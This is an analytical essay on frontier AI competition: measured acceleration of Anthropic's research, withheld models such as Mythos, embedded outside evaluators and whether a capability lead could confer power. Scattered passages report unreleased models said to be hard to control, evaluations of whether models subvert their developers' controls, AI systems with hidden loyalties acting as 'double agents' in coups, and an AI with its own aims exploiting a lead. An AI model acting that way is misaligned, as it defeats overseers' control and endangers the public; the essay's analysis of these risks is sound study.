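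Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

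Twice the old rate is much higher than an April estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, which put the engineering speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.6 times but the speed-up of AI progress as a whole at only 1.15 to 1.2 times. Its reasoning relies on the bottlenecks described above, and some invented weights show how they shrink the gain. If engineering is 70 per cent of research labour, and labour has a 70 per cent weight alongside compute in producing better algorithms, then algorithms improve 1.6^(0.7 × 0.7), or 1.26, times as fast. If algorithms account for 70 per cent of all progress, the total speed-up is 1.18 times. The gap between this and METR's estimate may reflect six months of better models, or one of the two estimates may be wrong.

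Outsiders cannot properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That motive is reasonable, and it is weak evidence about competition, since Anthropic evidently expects rivals to be able to use what it knows. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference in tone between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

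In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz goes much further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's forecast that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. These forecasts extend a trend measured over about a year, mostly on tasks with clear answers, to the part of research where METR found models weakest.

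The evidence from outside Anthropic is more mixed. METR's time horizons now double about twice as fast as its old estimate implied. But *METR Time Horizons*, written when METR updated its tests for 2026, already put growth at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as that training took up a larger share of compute. By November, growth had neither slowed nor noticeably sped up, so it seems more like fast, steady growth than a doubling time that keeps shrinking. However, METR changed its tasks during the year, which could hide a modest change of pace.

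In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. According to the news site Decrypt, about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more compute and investment in its organisation.

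Six weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities. He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He linked it to both faster releases and better models.

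Both statements could be true. If each improvement has become harder to find, AI may do much of the work at a laboratory without the laboratory's index rising any faster. AI can shorten the time between releases without making each release a bigger step. The situation may also have changed in the six weeks between the two statements. But only the October report rests on a measurement, and the head of a company that sells AI has reasons to describe its research as advanced. The measurement deserves more weight until Google publishes a new one.

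### How to tell whether the leader is compounding faster

If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed and Google's has not, that would be consistent with the early stages of an uneven feedback loop, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The two companies measured different things in different ways. METR's estimate of the acceleration also fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Anthropic may also have been partly catching up. An OpenAI model led Epoch AI's index for most of the period between August 2025 and May 2026, and a developer that catches up has to improve faster than the leader for a while.

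Public scores may miss part of the acceleration. It becomes clear when METR adds unreleased models, but Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos model.

The most useful test combines the gap in points with the lag in months, because the main possibilities affect them differently.

| What is happening | Gap in points | Lag in months |
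|---|---|---|
| Progress is speeding up and rivals follow the same path later | Grows | Stays the same |
| Progress is speeding up and rivals copy faster too | Stays the same | Shrinks |
| The leader's gains feed mainly its own research | Grows | Grows |

The last row describes the case in which the economists' prior is wrong. Suppose Anthropic and Google start level, and Anthropic begins gaining 30 points a year while Google continues to gain 15. The gap would be five points after four months and 15 after a year, and Google would then need another year at its old pace to reach the level Anthropic had already attained. If both gained 30 points a year, any existing gap in points would stay the same, but the trailing developer would reach the leader's current level in half the time it would take at 15.

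The case that AI feedback is widening a lead would be stronger if the lag lengthened over several generations of models and the leader's growth exceeded what its extra chips explain. A single widening gap would not be enough, because Llama's and OpenAI's fortunes show that developers fall behind and recover for ordinary reasons. It would also help if an outside evaluator used the same method to measure how much AI speeds up research at two or more companies, including with their unreleased models. Results on judgement tasks would be informative earlier than any of these. If models started to design evaluations that METR's staff wanted to use, the share of research that only people can do would be falling, and the limit on how much the leader could gain from AI improving AI would be rising.

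Up to the middle of 2026 there was no sign of this, either in the Chinese developers' lag or in the frequent changes of lead among the American companies. METR dates the start of Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025, and Fable 5.2 opened a five-point lead on Epoch AI's index only in November 2026. That lead is about four months of progress at the trend rate and about two at the doubled rate, so how long OpenAI and Google take to reach 174 points will be among the first real tests.

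## Can a developer keep its best model secret?

A company that kept its best model for its own staff could move well ahead while public rankings, which leave out unreleased models, still showed a close race. Rivals would also find the model harder to copy, because they could not buy its answers to train their own models (distillation) and would not learn which research ideas had worked unless someone told them. The economists' argument assumes that rivals can see what the leader has, so it is weaker if a developer is able and willing to hide a model for long.

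A company can withhold a model without keeping it secret. It can announce the model and describe it in detail while refusing to sell it. Rivals then know what is possible but cannot study the model's answers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the best-documented case so far.

### Reasons to sell and reasons to wait

A developer that keeps a model back gives up sales that it cannot fully recover later. Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by 47 per cent a quarter implies that a model worth $40 per million output tokens at launch would be worth

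$40 × 0.53 × 0.53 = $11

six months later. The loss is smaller if the company can go on selling an older model in the meantime, but its customers may leave for a rival's newer one.

Investors also want to see good products. In early September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to persuade Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe enough. Developers also learn from users. According to the same article, Anthropic had just updated its Fable and Mythos models to address complaints about the first release, including their cost and their tendency to refuse legitimate requests. Secrecy also makes recruiting harder, because researchers build their reputations on work that others can see.

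On the other hand, a developer that withholds a model can use it for its own research without helping other developers' researchers. It also has more chips for experiments, because it doesn't need any to serve that model to customers.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, has said that the owner of the first superhuman model would earn more by using it to trade in financial markets than by selling it. A company that did this would need no customers, so rivals could not query its model. With its trading profits, it would also avoid the problem Kokotajlo's critic raised, that a project that sells nothing runs short of money.

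Trading profits are limited, though, because larger trades move prices against the trader. Renaissance Technologies has therefore held its Medallion fund, one of the most profitable in history, to roughly $10 billion. A 60 per cent return on that sum is $6 billion a year, less than a tenth of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2026, although far more of it would be profit. A superhuman model might find many more such strategies, and then Mollick could be right. But Anthropic and OpenAI evidently still expect to earn more by selling access to their models.

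### Six weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave about 40 organisations access for cybersecurity work only. They included the 12 members of a partnership called Project Glasswing. In its public *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and risks in more than 240 pages, Anthropic says it decided against a general release largely because of the model's hacking skills. Without human help, Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic adds that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

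The system card also says that early signs during training suggested the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely, because it was worried that this one might damage the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. Anthropic's latest risk report before the announcement covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, so readers could not have learnt from it about the strongest model the company was using.

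Those 42 days are a minimum estimate of how long Anthropic had the model to itself. The company had seen signs of the model's ability before 24 February, and it later produced other versions. The system card does not give the date training ended.

Commercial motives may have mattered as well as safety, since a model that is expensive to run is easier to offer to 40 customers than to millions. The Wall Street Journal reported in April that the White House had also urged Anthropic, on national security grounds, not to give more organisations access.

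### How quickly OpenAI caught up

Anthropic expected other companies to need another six to 18 months to release a model with hacking abilities similar to those of its Mythos model, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April. Within days, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found it about level with Mythos.

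GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos solved 68.6 per cent. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which no model had completed before Mythos, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos in three. Ten attempts are too few to measure the gap well. A model with a true success rate of 50 per cent would succeed three times or fewer in about 17 per cent of ten-attempt tests, and one with a true rate of 10 per cent would succeed at least twice in about 26 per cent of them.

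OpenAI cannot have copied Mythos, because it released GPT-5.5 two or three weeks after Mythos was announced, and nobody can train and test a frontier model that quickly. The two companies must have been working towards similar abilities separately. Secrecy can slow imitation, but it doesn't stop a rival from making the same advance independently.

The institute's first comparison also used an old version of Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early tests used an internal copy saved partway through development, which was much weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. When the institute tested the newer version in May, Mythos was ahead again. It took over a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

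To judge the size of the jump, Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure exploit development, or writing code that takes advantage of a known flaw. The partners' version of Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which came out slightly later, was two or three months ahead, so the gap between the two models equalled about four months of progress at the usual pace.

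The two had looked similar partly because the older benchmarks were too easy for both. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a clear gap between them. One of these, ExploitBench, uses real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in web browsers.

At the trend rate, OpenAI would have matched the partners' version of Mythos around the end of August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, over possible critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI released Astra to the public in early September but at first kept its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. The timing fits the trend, but OpenAI's "critical" label comes from its own scale, not a comparison with Mythos. If Astra did match Mythos, the lead in exploit development lasted about five months from the announcement, slightly less than the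 shortest time Anthropic had expected.

### What the partners did with the head start

Anthropic held Mythos back so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. To test whether defenders had done so, Epoch AI used the public register of known flaws to count the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations disclosed. In April, the number rated high or critical was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline, and in May it was 262 per cent above. In June it reached about 1,500, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Luke Emberson of Epoch AI.

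Given the timing, AI very likely found many of these flaws, but Mythos's abilities may not be the only reason. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, and OpenAI had a similar programme. Defenders with that much computing power might have found many of the same flaws with older models. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos.

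Reports from the partners are also mixed. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos and other frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. But in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools the maintainers already used.

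Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them may be mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Both save time for teams that have to check hundreds of reports. The head start therefore helped defenders, although the money spent on searching may have helped as much as the better model.

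General customers got a model of this class on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement and 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using the early Mythos. Anthropic released the new model in two forms. It describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block work in risky fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos 5 as the version without those safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. Once Fable 5 was on sale, rivals could query it too, and the US agencies later alleged that Moonshot had used it to train Kimi K3.

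### Models that may never go on sale

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a better model, called Model 2, that it did not intend to sell. Staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, long agent tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it has no plan to release.

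Anthropic's description of its hidden model, Model 2, implies that it is modestly ahead of the company's own products. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company as calling Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also said it was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. It may therefore not know how far ahead the model is. A hidden model can also help its developer for months without any customer using it, by generating training data that passes some of its ability to later models.

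The gap between the companies' public and unreleased models may have grown by the autumn. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

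Mills's sources are anonymous, and the article gives no scores or dates, so "far more powerful" could describe a gap of a few months or a much larger one. Some results from unreleased models are public. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, that used an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. But models improve especially fast in mathematics, so the size of the hidden gap in other kinds of work is less clear.

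The gap between a company's internal and public models also differs from the gap between two companies. If Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back models of similar strength, neither has gained on the other, and both are more advanced than the public rankings show. Mills's report describes both companies in much the same terms, which is weak evidence that they are still close to each other and better evidence that they are moving further ahead of everyone who has to rely on public models.

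An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", because responsibility begins in training and extends to the company's own use of its models. Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. Neither company committed to releasing its best models or to keeping them private.

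Mills describes a proposal that could greatly reduce the revenue a company loses by withholding its best model. The company would use the model internally and sell the products it makes for business, science and mathematics. A customer who buys a finished proof sees far less of the model's output than one who can ask it millions of questions, so a rival would have less material for distilling the model. If the products sold well, the company would no longer have to choose between earning money and protecting its lead.

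Hiding the existence of a strong model seems much harder. More than two dozen people discussed the internal debates with one journalist, and Anthropic itself published the Riemann result. Even without knowing the methods, rivals now know that much stronger models are possible, and therefore that further spending is likely to pay off.

### What evaluators inside the companies can report

A few outsiders can now examine unreleased models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report*, a study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. In the autumn, Anthropic made a longer-term arrangement, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, with company equipment and desks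 in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) points out that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Bot Mutiny adds that METR took no payment for its first assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. But Anthropic can require redactions. It says that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Outsiders would need those compute and training details to work out how far ahead a developer is.

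METR published a heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed. It could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether the findings depended on that evidence, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four organisations:

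- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. OpenAI also plans to have it test the systems that monitor its models.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
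- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The paper calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

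In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

Most of this work concerns whether models behave as their developers intend. Only METR's study of research speed bears directly on who is ahead, and it covers one company. Once METR has worked inside both companies, it will be the outsider best placed to compare them. It could estimate how many months apart their best internal models are and publish that number without describing how either company trained them, if both agreed that the number was not a trade secret.

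### Counting the lead from the end of training

Release dates give the true lead only if both developers hold their models for equally long. Otherwise

true lead = gap between release dates + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

where the holding time runs from the end of training to the release. A developer that releases a model on the same day as its rival, after holding it for five months to the rival's one, is really four months ahead.

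For Mythos and GPT-5.5, the gap between the announcement of one and the release of the other was two to three weeks. Anthropic's holding time was at least six weeks if we count from its staff's first use of the early version, the only starting date it has published. The true lead then depends heavily on how long OpenAI had been using GPT-5.5 internally:

| OpenAI's holding time | Who was ahead |
|---|---|
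| None | Anthropic, by 8 to 9 weeks |
| 6 weeks | Anthropic, by 2 to 3 weeks |
| 12 weeks | OpenAI, by 3 to 4 weeks |

The table treats the two models as equally capable, which was roughly true of the early Mythos but not of the version partners received. If the table included Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month gap in exploit development, Anthropic would be ahead in every row, though only in that skill.

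OpenAI matched the early Mythos within weeks of the announcement and may have matched the stronger version within about five months. Competition therefore eroded this lead even though Anthropic sold the model to almost nobody. But this is weaker evidence about leads that a company hides completely, because Anthropic announced Mythos and published hundreds of pages about it. To measure a hidden lead, outsiders would need to know when each developer finished training its best model and how that model performed on a common test at that time.

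## Would a capability lead give power over everyone else?

A developer with the best model would still have to turn its lead into control over people who own factories, command armies and write laws. Today's AI companies are far too small to gain such control by outspending or outproducing the rest of the world. A government that took over its country's leading developers would be much better placed to do so, and very rapid growth could also improve the companies' chances.

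### Technologies that everyone ended up with

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that electricity, cars and computers made Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates rich but hardly changed the balance of power between countries, and that every developed country now has all three. He expects a country two years behind in AI to have slightly worse AI, and to catch up by stealing or copying. He makes an exception for a very fast take-off, in which a country six months behind could find overnight that its rival has fusion power and starships. He is sceptical of that scenario because AI needs so much compute.

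Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from adopting them, and expect large effects to take decades. If they are right, slow adoption reduces the value of a head start. Suppose an army needs three years to buy, test and learn to use a new AI system. A rival that gets an equally good model eight months later and also takes three years finishes eight months behind. If its officers adapt a year faster, it finishes first. The analyst Paul Scharre, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, calls the military contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition". He notes that AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget.

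An AI company also depends on people it does not control. Anthropic rents most of its computers, the chips in them are made in Taiwan, and courts and tax authorities can take money from its bank accounts. A better model would help the company bargain with these people, but they could still refuse to cooperate.

### The American monopoly on the bomb

The American nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months, from July 1945 to August 1949. The United States used two bombs against Japan. The Lowy Institute's Sam Roggeveen thinks the Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. But the monopoly gave the United States little control over the Soviet Union. While it lasted, communists took power in Czechoslovakia and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

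One reason was that the Americans had few bombs, about nine in 1946 and 170 in 1949. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself force a surrender.

The American government was also unwilling to start such a war, although the philosopher Bertrand Russell was open to a preventive attack on the Soviet Union while the US nuclear monopoly lasted (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). A dictator, or an AI system with aims of its own, might have tried to gain more from the same lead.

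The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has other weaknesses. Alexander points out that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, because there is no slightly worse bomb that destroys half a city. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, whose American inventors faced rivals with planes that were only somewhat less stealthy. A lead in AI therefore looks less valuable than a lead in nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are also easier to control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* explains that they depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that made controls somewhat enforceable. By contrast, a thief can copy a model's weights onto a few disks, although running many copies still takes a lot of chips.

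The main difference in the other direction is that a bomb cannot design better bombs or do other useful work, while AI can do both. AI progress is also faster. The American stockpile doubled about every eight and a half months between 1946 and 1949, so the monopoly lasted for almost six doublings. At METR's latest doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, a developer eight months behind trails by a little over two doublings. It would trail by six only if task lengths started doubling every six weeks. Bomb counts and task lengths are not really comparable, but the calculation shows how an eight-month lead could matter as much as a four-year one.

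### How small the largest developers are

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion is about 0.05 per cent of that, and adding OpenAI's $50 billion brings the total to about 0.1 per cent. These percentages overstate the companies' share of world output, because output includes only the value a company adds, and Anthropic spends more than half its revenue on computing power.

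So far the industry fits Hanson's expectation that any single venture will be tiny beside the economy. For Anthropic's revenue to equal half of today's world output, it would have to grow about 920-fold. The time this would take depends on how fast it grows:

| Yearly growth in revenue | Years to reach $60 trillion |
|---|---|
| Twofold | 9.9 |
| Threefold | 6.2 |
| Tenfold | 3.0 |

No company can keep up such growth by taking business from others. Wages make up roughly half of world income, so to reach $60 trillion in revenue by replacing workers, a company would have to take over nearly every job on Earth at present rates of pay. Competition between AI developers would push the price of that work far below the old wages. The calculation would change if the world economy started to grow very fast and one company received most of the growth. The first sign would be one developer's revenue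 continuing to multiply after it had passed a few per cent of world output, while its rivals' revenue stalled.

Revenue measures only what a company can buy. It is a poor measure of what a company could do by breaking into computers, deceiving officials or building new weapons, so the small share is better evidence against an economic takeover than against a violent one.

### One country outgrowing the rest

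Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, describes how a country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, by coming to produce almost everything. Ordinary growth would not achieve this, because two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. But advanced AI and robots would let a country turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. Davidson therefore thinks that growth could speed up as an economy gets larger:

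output after t years = Y ÷ (1 − kYt)

where Y is starting output and k is the strength of the feedback. Suppose the world divides into two blocs that share neither goods nor technology. The leader starts with 60 units of output and the follower with 40, and k is 0.001, so the leader at first grows by about 6 per cent a year and the follower by about 4 per cent.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
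|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula gives infinite output before the end of year 17, so it must fail at some point. Until it does, the larger bloc's share keeps rising only because it started larger.

A leader would need to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with each other and form a larger bloc. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent.

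Davidson thinks the spread of technology is the most convincing objection. American AI systems would earn the most by working with factories and workers abroad, for instance by telling workers in Germany how to build better robots with their existing machines, which would leave the robots in Germany. If several American companies sold such advice, competition would force their prices down, and the German manufacturers might keep most of the gains. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid its companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson thinks this would require unusual internal coordination, and that the most likely version is a group of allies extending today's controls on chip exports.

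A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects far fewer secrets to leak once AI does the research, because no human employees would know them and no human spies could join the team. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument is good for software but weaker for robots and other machines, which a buyer can take apart. A small country would also need much longer to build factories than to improve its software, and rivals could catch up in AI during that time.

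A single company would find this harder still. Davidson imagines one that has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of machines and buildings, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If it had nine months before a rival caught up, its machines would have to double in number every month:

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

He estimated one doubling a year just after human-level AI, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later came to think faster doubling was more plausible, because AI might by then be well beyond human level. He still considers it unlikely that a company could outgrow the world, since it would also have to keep the government from intervening.

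### Could AI defeat a nuclear power?

A faster way to dominate is to win a war. Katzke and Futerman point out that AI would first have to undermine nuclear deterrence, and the political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he writes that nuclear weapons make North Korea quite secure against invasion, even though it has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States. He concludes that even huge economic growth would not let a state conquer a rival that could destroy some of its cities.

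AI could overturn nuclear deterrence only by enabling a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's weapons or a defence that stopped them all. Suppose a country has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent for each weapon, this rises to 90 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing a city. The attacker could not rehearse the strike, so it could not be confident of these odds. The defender could also add decoys, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country, where even a perfect missile shield would not stop them.

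A cyberattack is more worrying because it could disable many weapons at once, so the chances of disabling each one would not be independent. Fearon replies that countries can disconnect their nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now. The effect would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it by bombing the country or overthrowing its government. He admits that AI able to control people's minds would defeat these precautions, but he thinks this is fanciful.

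Fearon's argument applies only to countries with nuclear weapons and, less surely, their allies. He accepts that the first state to use AI well on the battlefield could take land from a country without nuclear weapons, or a strip of marginal territory from one that has them. So a leader in AI could gain a great deal of power over most countries without having a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense.

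### Seizing power inside one country

Nuclear weapons do not protect a country from its own rulers. To stage a coup today, a leader needs soldiers, police and officials, and many of them may refuse to help. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Fearon cites, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company might replace these people with AI systems loyal to only one person. This loyalty might be hard to detect, and the systems might control armies of robots and drones.

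The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that governments may come to need advanced AI. If AI can find software flaws faster than people can fix them, police and soldiers will need AI to defend against attackers who use it. If AI is rapidly improving itself, a company a few months ahead might have the only AI good enough for the job. The whole government would then depend on that company, and if the AI secretly obeyed the chief executive, the government would in effect be staffed with double agents. The company could also keep the AI for itself and use it to develop weapons.

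Competition helps here as long as rivals remain close in capability. A defence ministry can then buy from three suppliers and use one company's AI to look for hidden loyalties in another's. But this protects the ministry only from its suppliers. A president who controls the ministry chooses the suppliers and can tell all of them what to build.

Competition between companies also doesn't restrain a government that takes them over. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, recalls that Henry Ford's factories switched from cars to bombers during the Second World War. He describes a scenario in which security worries turn the AI giants into public-private partnerships inside the security state. These partnerships could punish a whole country by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho writes that this danger depends on how easily others can catch up with the best models. But how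 easily American companies catch up with one another matters less if one government controls them all.

A takeover would also pool computing power. At the end of 2025, the five leading American developers together used about six times as much computing power as all Chinese companies owned. By merging them, the American government could replace a close race with a single project that had several times the computing power of any foreign rival, even counting the machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

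The citizens of the leading country would also have reason to worry. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give its controllers unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks could contain.

### Small forces that conquered large states

Kokotajlo, who argued that even a gradual take-off could produce one winner, has cited the early Spanish and Portuguese conquests as precedents. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and captured the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque used a few ships to take Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515. In each case a small group with somewhat better technology and more experience of such wars gained control over a much larger population.

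Historians object that the conquerors owed much of their success to disease and local allies. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders, including an emperor. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war. Afonso had no help from disease, but he took ports and did not try to conquer the large inland states.

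The objection weakens the claim that a small technological lead is enough to conquer an empire. Some of the worry remains, though, because the Spanish ended up ruling their allies as well as their enemies. An AI or its owner could likewise recruit governments, companies and voters who expected to gain from its victory.

But the Aztecs and Incas had never seen steel swords, horses or ocean-going ships, and had no time to copy them. AI developers use the same chips and many of the same methods, and they can usually buy access to each other's products. The Spanish conquests are therefore a better guide to a sudden, secret leap in AI than to the leads developers have had since 2023.

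Carvalho also gives the example of Japan's samurai, who were highly skilled swordsmen but no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. The government defeated this warrior class with technology it had bought from abroad, so a technology that spreads quickly between countries can still shift power sharply inside one of them.

### Rivals that act first

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to stop it beforehand. *Superintelligence Strategy* builds on this idea to describe "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a name that recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state considering building a superintelligence for itself would expect others to sabotage the project, and so would hold back. The possible attacks escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say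 they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. They recommend making it more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities and agreeing on inspections.

If the threat of sabotage worked, it would limit leads that competition had failed to limit. Suppose a leader is eight months ahead and each act of sabotage sets it back three months. Three successful attacks would wipe out the lead. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that a few months of delay would achieve much, and he is probably right that sabotage cannot stop superintelligence for good. But such delays would matter more in preventing one country from reaching superintelligence long before the others, because leads last only months.

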